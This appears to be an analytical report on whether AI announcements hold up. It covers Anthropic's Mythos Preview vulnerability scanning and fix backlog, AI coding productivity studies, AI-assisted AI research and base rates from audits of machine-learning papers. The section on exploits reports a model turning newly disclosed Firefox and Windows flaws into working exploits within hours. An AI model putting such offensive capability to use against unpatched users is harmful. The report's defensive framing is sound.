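A Mythos scan of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, produced only five findings. Garrity reports that one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Epoch AI adds that the vulnerability was of low severity, and that Daniel Stenberg, cURL's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that the model found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools had. Those tools had already searched cURL, which is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so few flaws may have been left to find. The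 result is strong evidence that Mythos Preview does not find serious flaws everywhere, but weak evidence about how it would perform on less closely examined software.

Glasswing partners had better experiences. Mozilla compared Mythos to elite security researchers, though the model had found no new kinds of flaws. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. These companies chose to join the project, and Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so their accounts deserve less weight than the counts of fixed flaws.

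### Why so few flaws had been fixed

Before most findings can make anyone safer, a reviewer has to reproduce the problem, judge its severity and write a report. A maintainer then has to confirm the flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else and release it. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step on its side. By November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings but sent only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they lack the capacity to report.

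Anthropic has partly avoided this bottleneck by sending 3,225 findings, or 63% of the total, directly to maintainers without the same outside check. Some maintainers asked for unreviewed findings, but others, who may be unpaid volunteers, have to spot the false alarms themselves. Techzine reported in May that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

From 22 May to 2 November, about 21 flaws were reported a day and about 3 were fixed, so the backlog of reported but unfixed flaws grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At 3 fixes a day, clearing it would take about four years even if no more reports arrived. That figure is not a forecast, because maintainers won't fix every finding and many of the reports are recent. But the backlog shows that finding flaws faster would now add little unless fixing also sped up.

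The backlog also gives other people time to find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic told them about it. An attacker could also find a flaw before Anthropic reports it.

The public record also misses some of the benefits. Anthropic normally keeps the details of a flaw secret until a disclosure period ends, and maintainers sometimes release a fix without a public notice. The dashboard covers only open-source software, so it leaves out anything that Apple or Microsoft fixed in their private code. On the other hand, a fix counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if few users have installed it.

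### Exploits within hours

Delays in installing fixes have become more dangerous. A fix often reveals where the flaw was, so attackers can target anyone who hasn't updated. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that, in Anthropic's research, Mythos turned newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits in hours rather than the weeks this used to take. The flaws were disclosed after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic was testing its own model, but the result agrees with Epoch AI's finding about exploits.

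If attackers can work this fast, a company that installs updates once a month needs faster updates more than it needs a better way of finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues recommend measures that don't require access to Mythos Preview. They advise companies to automate updates and treat security fixes as urgent, including fixes to the outside code that their own programs rely on. They also suggest that developers release fixes as soon as they are ready instead of waiting for the next scheduled update.

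Anthropic has since widened access for defenders. On 6 October it launched a programme that offers security professionals three levels of access and includes a newer Mythos model. It also moved Glasswing members into the programme. The original restriction now looks more like a head start of several months than a permanent ban.

There is much less evidence about attacks than about fixes. By June, sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without causing a cyber catastrophe. This counts against the most alarming predictions about models at GPT-5.5's level, but Mythos Preview was better at exploits. Because few people could use Mythos Preview, a few months without a catastrophe were likely whether or not an unrestricted release would have been dangerous, so they are little evidence either way. Successful attackers also have good reason to hide which tools they used.

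### Overhyped or early?

There is a case that Mythos Preview was overhyped. After almost seven months, maintainers had fixed fewer than 2% of the candidate flaws, and of the flaws they assessed, they rated barely half as serious. Cheaper models in a good harness can find at least some of the same flaws. Anthropic wrote in April that companies could probably find hundreds of vulnerabilities with models already on sale, which makes it harder to credit Mythos Preview with everything that Project Glasswing found.

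The case for "early" is that fixes take months, and their number grew more than sixfold between May and November. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports. The claim about exploits has also held up well, with support from a government institute and from benchmarks that Anthropic did not design. On this view, the share of fixes is low mostly because too few people are available to handle the findings, rather than because few of the flaws are real.

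The second case is stronger, and as of November 2026 the announcement gets a provisional grade of "durable improvement", which can't be final before April 2027. Outsiders use the model and its successors, and the published number of fixed flaws has risen, though partly because of the $100 million. The number of serious vulnerabilities found at Epoch AI's 21 organisations rose to 3.6 times the earlier level, which would be enough for "transformative within a field" if the increase lasted and extended to software in general. But the figure covers only two months at a small group of organisations, and it doesn't measure whether software became safer.

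## Claims that AI writes most of a company's code

Programmers are having trouble keeping up with checking the code that AI writes, as software maintainers did with the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Several companies report what share of their code AI writes. Google has put the share of its new code at 25%, then 50%, then 75%. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged (added to its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. On the day of any of these announcements, a reader could have concluded that the company's engineers used AI heavily, but could not have estimated from the share alone how much more software they produced.

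### What the share counts

Anthropic counts the lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude, and puts their share at 80%. The company considers this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work, and because the remaining lines include code that ordinary programs generate automatically. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

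A company could truthfully announce very different percentages depending on whether it counts lines of code or changes. If AI writes 900 lines in one change and people write ten lines in each of nine others, AI has written 91% of the lines but only 10% of the changes.

Companies that sell AI use it more than most. Fortune (2026) reported that AI wrote 70–90% of the code at Anthropic in January and about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in public Python code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of them in the US. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of the merged changes it examined by the end of its study period, which is a minimum because AI often leaves no trace.

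### Why a high share implies no particular gain

Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them writing code. The other 28 go to working out what to build, reviewing colleagues' code, testing and meetings. AI now writes 75% of her code, which used to take her nine hours. If she didn't have to check any of it, she could finish her usual week's work in 31 hours, so her output could rise by 40/31 − 1, or 29%. If checking takes half as long as writing, the gain is 13%. If the code is unfamiliar and takes longer to check than to write, she gets less done than before.

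| AI's share of her code | No checking | Checking takes half as long as writing | Checking takes 25% longer than writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +8% | +4% | −2% |
| 50% | +18% | +8% | −4% |
| 75% | +29% | +13% | −5% |

Even if AI wrote all her code and she checked none of it, her output would rise by only 43%, because the other 28 hours of work would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The example may understate the gain from current tools, which can also test code and find bugs, reducing the 28 hours.

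It also assumes, often wrongly, that AI replaces code she would have written anyway. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% was still about 1.6 times the 2024 amount. So most of Claude's code came on top of what people were already producing. Some of it was valuable, such as 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. But Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

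### Two trials with opposite results

GitHub ran an early randomised trial of Copilot, its tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The 95 participants had to write a very simple web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot finished 56% faster (95% interval 21% to 89%). *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that this task is unlike most programming and that the model had probably seen many similar servers in training. The task was also nearly all coding, so the gain would apply only to the part of an ordinary week spent coding.

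Becker and colleagues at METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, tested AI on real work instead. They recruited 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

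The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

The interval almost reaches zero, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. The setting was also hard for AI, because the developers knew their projects well and the projects had strict standards. Fewer than half of the developers had previously used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial. The gap between the speedup developers believed they got and the measured result is more useful for judging announcements, since companies often support their claims with staff surveys. In March 2026, for example, the median Anthropic researcher estimated that Mythos Preview had raised their output about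 fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's work as one reason.

### Why the slowdown may no longer hold

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted AI would help a lot.

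METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI cuts her total time by 20%, but if she holds back those four tasks, the experiment will show no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

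METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more. The first trial is still good evidence about the tools of early 2025. Some later accounts don't report the change in METR's estimate. For example, *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, although it went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup.

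Surveys suggest larger gains. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might spend an hour building a dashboard that would once have taken a week, even though the project doesn't much need it. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

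Records of AI use have the same problem. METR's analysis of transcripts (2026) found that AI cut the time seven of METR's staff spent on the tasks they did with it by a factor of 1.5 to 13, and treats this as a rough upper limit on their real gain. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its estimates of engineers' effort, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

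### One company's attempt to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

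That ratio also reflects other changes at the company. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate was that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. Output rose about 12% as soon as developers started using AI, and the rest of the gain accumulated with use.

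The estimated effect depends on the method. A simple average over all months of AI use showed a gain of 42%, but two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted showed gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Those two probably understate the effect, because they exclude the company-wide rise in early 2026 even if AI caused much of it.

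The developers do not seem to have met the target by gaming it. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so they weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This difference helps reconcile the result with METR's first trial, which used mature projects. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their estimate as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

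Reviewers could not keep up with the total number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests.

Less human review did not lead to more reversed changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a fault can cause an outage even if no one reverses the change that introduced it. *Vibe Coding* cites data from Faros on 22,000 developers, in which bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output. Faros sells tools for monitoring engineering teams, but its data measure failures more directly than counts of reversed changes do.

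### From code to finished products

A merged change still has to become part of a product that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for a developer who adopts all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

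| Stage | Output relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human work that AI does not replace at each stage. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version of their model, with both inputs equally important and human effort fixed at 1, output is

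Y = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3),

where A is the amount of code that reaches reviewers. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and an unlimited supply of code would add almost nothing more. Faster review, by contrast, would allow the extra code to become extra software.

The exact figures should be treated with some caution. They average each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts for more than someone who goes from 100 to 150. With agents that work alongside the programmer, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The estimate for releases also covers only people who had published a release shortly before adopting AI, so the rows describe somewhat different groups. And when Demirer and colleagues applied the method to two tools that don't use AI,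 they found that commits rose by 14% and 23%, perhaps because people adopt new tools when they are about to get busier. That bias is small next to a 180% rise in commits, but a similar bias in releases could account for much of their 30% rise.

The study also covers four app marketplaces. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. Either the additional apps are worse, or users have no more time to discover and try them than before. The study does not cover software that companies build for themselves, where developers don't have to attract users and more of the gain may remain.

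AI coding tools nevertheless meet the grade "transformative within a field" as of late 2026, because more than half of programmers use them for a core task. He and colleagues cite a survey in which over 70% of developers said they used AI every day. The tools would not yet qualify on output, since a 30% rise in releases is far below the twofold change the grade requires.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

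In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index. According to the index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make the ratings. It has also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

These findings are compatible. If 26% of the work stopped taking any human time and the rest took as long as before, Anthropic would get about 1.35 times as much done (1/0.74). On the same assumptions, Claude would have to take on half of the work to double the pace. The true gain could be smaller, because people still supervise Claude, or larger, because Claude also helps with the work it doesn't lead.

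On one reading, the index resembles the share of AI-written code, and human judgement and computing power will continue to limit the pace. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck and its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. Claude's judgement is also uneven. At 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview for the next step, and a Claude judge preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

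The other reading is that a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months matters more than the current level, and that a test for a twofold acceleration will detect the change late. Claude has improved very quickly at research tasks with a clear goal. In Anthropic's standard test of making training code run faster, its best average result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. In an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers closed 23% of the performance gap in about a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97%. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

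The absence of a twofold acceleration is better evidence of the present effect than the index is, because it concerns progress rather than who did the work. The effect could still be large. At 1.5 times the old pace, two years of progress would take 16 months. Outside measurements cannot yet show how large the effect is. Top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were still on their earlier trend in June 2026, but Anthropic had done most of the research behind its June model at a time when Claude led very little of the work.

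## How often large claims hold up

The announcements described so far are famous or instructive, so their success rate is a poor guide to how the next one will turn out. Better base rates come from studies that selected claims by a set rule and then counted how many held up. Most of these studies cover academic papers, and each defines failure differently.

### COVID-19 models that no hospital could use

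*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed AI models meant to detect COVID-19, or predict how ill a patient would become, from chest X-rays and CT scans. The reviewers searched for every paper and preprint on such models from 1 January to 3 October 2020. They found 2,212 studies, of which 415 looked relevant and 62 described their methods well enough to assess. They judged that none of the models in those 62 studies was fit for clinical use.

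Many of the models had excellent reported scores, including accuracies of up to 99% on X-rays. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues explain in a preprint of the review (2020) why those scores meant little. Only 13 of the 61 papers in the preprint (the review itself counts 62) claimed to have tested the model on data from a different source, and one of those tests mistakenly used data from the model's own training set. In some papers the patients without COVID-19 were children, so a model could score well by learning to tell a child's chest from an adult's.

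The reviewers assessed how each study was designed and reported but did not rerun the models, so a few of the models may have worked. If one in 20 such models were fit for use, a sample of 62 would still contain none about 4% of the time, so the true rate could have been as high as about 5%. The review also covers the first months of an emergency, when good data were scarce. It doesn't show that AI fails in medical imaging generally, and the randomised trial of cancer detection described earlier suggests otherwise.

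### Weak baselines

Whether a new method beats an old one depends partly on how well the researchers ran the old one. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined this for the equations that describe how fluids move. Engineers already have standard programs for solving these equations, and the main attraction of machine learning is speed. McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every article that compared the speed of the two approaches, leaving out one popular technique already known to be slower. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster.

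Of those 76 articles, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, one that understated what existing methods could do. Two more may have done so, and 14 used a strong baseline.

One common mistake was to compare speeds without matching accuracy. Suppose a standard program needs 100 seconds to get within 0.1% of the right answer but only 2 seconds to get within 3%. A neural network that gets within 3% in 1 second is 100 times faster than the program's first run, but only twice as fast as the equally accurate second run. The other common mistake was to compare a network with a slow or outdated program when a much better one existed.

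McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited articles, with stronger baselines. The stronger baseline beat machine learning in seven but not in the other three, one of which came from the most cited of all 76 articles. A weak baseline is therefore a good reason to doubt a claim but does not prove it false.

On the day of an announcement, a reader who cannot judge the baseline directly can still use the size of the claim as a clue to whether the baseline is weak. Eleven of the 76 articles claimed a speed-up of at least a thousandfold, and all eleven used a weak baseline. None of the 14 articles with a strong baseline claimed more than a fivefold speed-up. This is partly because understating the old method's performance inflates the gain.

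Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, provide an older example. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found 18 papers from four conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed a neural network for this task. They could obtain working code and data for only seven. Simple older methods, when carefully tuned, often beat six of those seven.

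On one dataset, recommending the same popular items to everybody put the right item in the top five 54% of the time. A neural network did so 42% of the time, and its designers had not tried the simpler approach.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to six conferences and 26 papers. The team could rerun 12 of them, and older methods outperformed 11 of those. Because the other 14 could not be tested, the share of the whole sample that older methods would beat is somewhere between 42% and 96%. The 11 outperformed methods did make recommendations, but they were no improvement on what already existed.

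### Data leakage

A model can also do well on a test because of data leakage, which gives it information it would not have in real use. The training data may overlap with the test data, or one of the inputs may give away the answer, as when a model "predicts" diabetes from records that include insulin prescriptions. The test cases may also differ from the cases the claim is about.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, looked for leakage in research on predicting civil wars. Complex machine-learning models seemed to predict these wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, but all four papers that claimed this had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, which let information from the test data affect the training. After Kapoor and Narayanan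 corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression. They say nobody could have found any of these errors by reading the papers.

Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists reviews that found data leakage in published research. The May 2024 version covers 41 reviews in 30 fields and 648 affected papers. Those totals don't give a failure rate, because the list collects known failures. Twenty of the reviews report how many papers they examined, and together they found problems in 560 of 1,014, or 55%. The share in individual reviews ranged from 15% to 100%. People are more likely to audit a field they already distrust, so the rate across all research that uses machine learning is probably lower than 55%.

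The list includes the COVID-19 review but counts only 16 of the 62 papers as affected, because the list is concerned with leakage. The same papers therefore have a failure rate of 26% for leakage and 100% for clinical use. Leakage doesn't prove that a conclusion is wrong. Narayanan says several of his own papers have had reproducibility failures.

### Reasoning models in 2025

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many groups tried to improve small reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer. They often measured progress on the AIME mathematics contest. The 2024 contest has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that the same model's score could change by more than 10 points from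 one run to the next. Running it on different hardware could change the score by up to 8 points.

"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" retested many reasoning models under uniform conditions, averaging ten runs on each AIME math contest. Developers had made eight of these models by using reinforcement learning to improve the accuracy of models trained on R1's answers. Only one of the eight, DeepScaleR, showed a clear improvement across the tests. It scored 37% on the 2024 contest and 30% on the 2025 contest, while the model it started from scored 29% and 22%. Two others improved modestly on the 2024 contest, but most of the gain did not carry over to the 2025 contest. The remaining five showed no significant improvement, although the developers of three of them had reported strong gains.

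Another claim in the same field, that models improve when trained to imitate worked reasoning from larger models, held up well. Scores rose consistently, even on newer problems. One such model, OpenThinker, scored 31% on the 2024 contest and 26% on the 2025 contest, up from 12% and 7%. Reinforcement learning also helped models that had not already learned from R1. A large part of the research on small reasoning models therefore held up.

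Hochlehnert and colleagues chose recent, mostly small models that anyone could download, without drawing a formal sample. Their results don't show how much reinforcement learning helped the largest commercial models. OpenAI's 2026 audits of coding benchmarks are newer, but they counted faulty test problems rather than failed claims.

### 101 promises from medicine

The studies of AI research mostly examined whether a result was real. In medicine, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) tracked what became of promising results over about two decades. The researchers searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading journals and found 101 articles that clearly promised a new treatment or a new way to prevent disease. They checked how far each promised advance had got toward clinical use by October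 2002.

| Stage reached | Findings | Share of all 101 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% | 70% |
| Licensed for use | 5 | 5% | 26% |
| In wide use | 1 | 1% | 20% |

Most of the findings never led to a published randomised trial. Medicine may have been bad at developing good ideas, or, as Ioannidis suggests in *Materializing research promises*, laboratory scientists may often have claimed too much because they had an oversimplified picture of disease. The two explanations call for different reforms, but which one is right doesn't change the estimated chance that a new finding will reach patients.

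Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of a trial. Findings with an author from a company moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast as those without one (95% interval 3 to 19). Companies may have sped up the work, or they may have joined the projects that already looked best. Either way, readers could use the author list to help judge a finding's prospects on the day it was published.

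Two decades may be too short a follow-up. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a median of 24 years from a basic discovery to the first highly cited study in people, among discoveries that led to one. However, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that a technology without a published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. The sample is also small, so one success in 101 is consistent with a true rate from almost zero to about 5%.

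The findings are a reasonable reference class for claims that AI will lead to new drugs. They are more than 40 years old, and biology has changed a great deal since then, but new drugs still have to pass clinical trials. The findings are a poor guide to claims about chatbots, which millions of people can try on the day of release.

### Why company announcements need other rates

None of these studies sampled announcements by AI companies. A systematic count of such announcements and their outcomes would be more useful, especially if it included dated product promises, such as driverless cars by a certain year. It is not clear whether anyone has made one. Without such a count, readers don't know how often promised products arrive, how late they are, or how many projects companies quietly drop. Someone would have to record every announcement as it was made, with a date and a test for success,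 rather than collect examples afterwards, because people forget most of the promises that came to nothing.

The rates at which claims in academic papers hold up probably don't apply to new frontier models. Few people rerun an ordinary paper's experiments, so a weak baseline can go unnoticed for years. Thousands of people test a leading model within days, and they would soon catch a laboratory that invented a score. Frontier laboratories therefore have less opportunity than academics to report false numbers, but they have as much reason to choose flattering comparisons. Astra's record ARC-AGI score, for example, was real, but OpenAI compared it with scores from a different harness.

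Customers are the main check on claims made at product launches. They soon notice if a tool does not work, but they rarely publish what they find, and a claim such as "makes teams more productive" is too vague for anyone to refute. A promise about a future product is even harder to check. It can attract investors and staff now, and any embarrassment if it fails is years away.

The audits also mostly covered claims that a new method beats an existing one. Weak baselines matter much less when a laboratory says it has solved an open mathematical problem. Even there, success rates depend on the class of problem, and ranged from under 1% to 70% across different sets.

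### Stricter questions have lower rates

People who disagree about how often AI claims hold up may be defining success differently. In the medical study, 19% of the promises had led to a favourable trial, 5% to a licence and 1% to wide use. Someone could cite any of the three as the success rate.

Three tests suit AI announcements: whether the claim is true as stated, whether the product is still useful after two years, and whether it transformed a field. Field transformation is nearly always rarer than usefulness, but a product can be useful even if the claim made for it is false. For example, a developer might report a hundredfold speed-up for a useful program when the fair figure is twofold. OpenAI made only modest claims for ChatGPT, so the accuracy of those claims is a poor guide to its effects. The chance that a product will be useful can therefore be higher than the chance that the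 claim about it is literally true.

### The trouble with famous examples

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 announcements turn out to be useful, and that ten years later people remember 30 of the 50 successes and 20 of the 950 failures. Among the remembered announcements, 60% succeeded, compared with 5% of all announcements. Someone who judges from the remembered ones will therefore overestimate how often announcements succeed, while someone who collects scandals will underestimate it.

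The cases in the preceding sections have this problem too. Seven of the ten graded announcements and tools earned at least "durable improvement", but many of them are known today because they succeeded, so 70% is not a base rate.

Readers can see how much publicity an announcement gets on the day, but publicity is not good evidence of quality. In McGreivy and Hakim's sample, 13 of the 14 articles with more than 100 citations used a weak baseline, compared with 47 of the other 62. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that the most-cited articles were more careful. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study which found that papers that fail to replicate tend to be cited more than papers that replicate.

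Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, describes an extreme case. In 1994 *Nature* announced the discovery of a gene for osteoporosis on its cover. The gene supposedly explained 75% of the genetic variation in bone density. Three years later the researchers acknowledged a laboratory error, and a study about 100 times larger eventually found that the gene explained less than 1%.

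### Starting ranges

The table gives starting ranges for a reader who knows only the type of claim. Entries marked J are the author's judgement. The others are based on the studies above, although setting their endpoints also required some judgement.

| Kind of claim | True as stated | Still useful after two years | Transformed a field within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper says machine learning beats an established method | 10–45% | 5–20% (J) | Under 1% (J) |
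| A laboratory releases a frontier model and reports its test scores | 80–95% (J) | 60–90% (J) | 2–10% (J) |
| A company launches an AI product that customers can use at once | 50–80% (J) | 20–50% (J) | 1–3% (J) |
| A company promises an AI product by a certain date | 10–30% (J) | 5–25% (J) | Under 3% (J) |
| A laboratory finding promises a new treatment | 12–28% (favourable trial within about 20 years) | 2–11% (licensed after about 20 years) | 0–5% (wide use after about 20 years) |

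A dated promise counts as "true as stated" if the product arrives on time and does what the company said, and the two-year period starts on the promised date. The medical row uses the original study's longer periods and different tests, so its numbers are not directly comparable with the others. A new treatment has almost no chance of reaching ordinary patients within two years.

The range of 10–45% for papers is wide because the audits' results differ. A strong baseline was present in 18% of the fluid articles, one in eight of the retested reasoning models showed a clear gain, and 45% of the papers in the leakage reviews had none of the errors those reviews looked for. A paper that passes one of these checks may fail the others, so it is safer to start from the lower half of the range.

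Frontier models get high figures for usefulness partly because the test is easy to pass. A laboratory normally builds its next model on the last one, and the successor's users count too. The figures for transforming a field are low because fields usually change through a series of releases, as programming did, and a single release rarely deserves most of the credit. The figures for product launches and dated promises have the weakest support, and a good count of past announcements could easily change them by 20 percentage points.

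### Choosing between reference classes

Many announcements belong to more than one row. If a laboratory says its new model has designed a promising drug, the second row is a reasonable guide to whether the model's test scores are real, but the last row is a better guide to whether patients will benefit, because clinical trials are the bottleneck. Using the second row for both would make the drug look much too likely to succeed.

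It is tempting to choose a class that closely resembles the new claim, but such a class may contain only a few cases. One compromise is to combine it with a broader class:

estimate = (s + w × b) / (n + w)

Here *s* is the number of successes among *n* close cases, *b* is the base rate in the broader class, and *w* is the number of close cases the base rate counts as. Suppose all three earlier announcements about AI weather forecasting proved useful, the base rate is 20%, and the reader sets *w* to 10. The estimate is then (3 + 10 × 0.2) / (3 + 10), or about 38%. With 30 successes in 30 close cases, it would be 80%. The choice of *w* is also a judgement. It should be high if the close cases are hard to tell apart from the rest of the broader class, and low if there is a good reason why they would turn out differently, such as the public test that weather forecasts face every day.

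## What independent checks and track records add

Before anyone has tested a new paper's claim, a reader can use the base rate to estimate its chance of being right. If about 20% of similar papers have held up, that estimate is about 20%. If an outside group then confirms the result, how much the reader should raise that estimate depends on how often such a check passes true claims and how often it passes false ones.

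### Updating with odds

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and the check passes 90% of true claims and 15% of false ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.15, or 6, so it raises the odds that the claim is true from 0.25 to 1.5. That is a probability of 60%, which still leaves a 40% chance that the claim is false. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.85, or about 0.12, and lowers the probability from 20% to about 3%.

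A check's value depends mainly on how rarely it passes false claims. If this check passed every true claim instead of 90% of them, a pass would raise the probability that the claim is true to 62%, instead of about 60%. If it passed only 3% of false claims instead of 15%, a pass would raise that probability to 88%.

A replication repeats the original test under the same conditions. Many checks change the conditions, which makes their results much weaker evidence about the original claim. Suppose a developer reports a high score using one harness, and an outsider gets a low score using a simpler one. If a low score was 70% likely even if the developer's report was accurate, and 75% likely if it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.93, and the reader's probability that the report is accurate falls from 20% to 19%. AISLE's first test had a similar problem, since it gave small models the faulty function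 instead of the whole codebase.

A result that is weak evidence on one question can be strong evidence on another. The released o3's lower score cast little doubt on the preview's record, but customers could learn a lot from it about what they were buying. A pass under harder conditions is also informative. If 30% of true claims and 2% of false ones would pass a harder test, a pass raises the probability that a claim is true from 20% to 79%.

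### When two checks count as one

Two independent passes, each with a ratio of 6, multiply the odds by 36 and raise the probability from 20% to 90%. But suppose both groups used the same data, which contained leaked answers. A false claim that passed the first check would then probably pass the second. If the second check passes 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones that have already passed the first, its ratio is only 1.6, and the two passes together raise the probability to about 70%.

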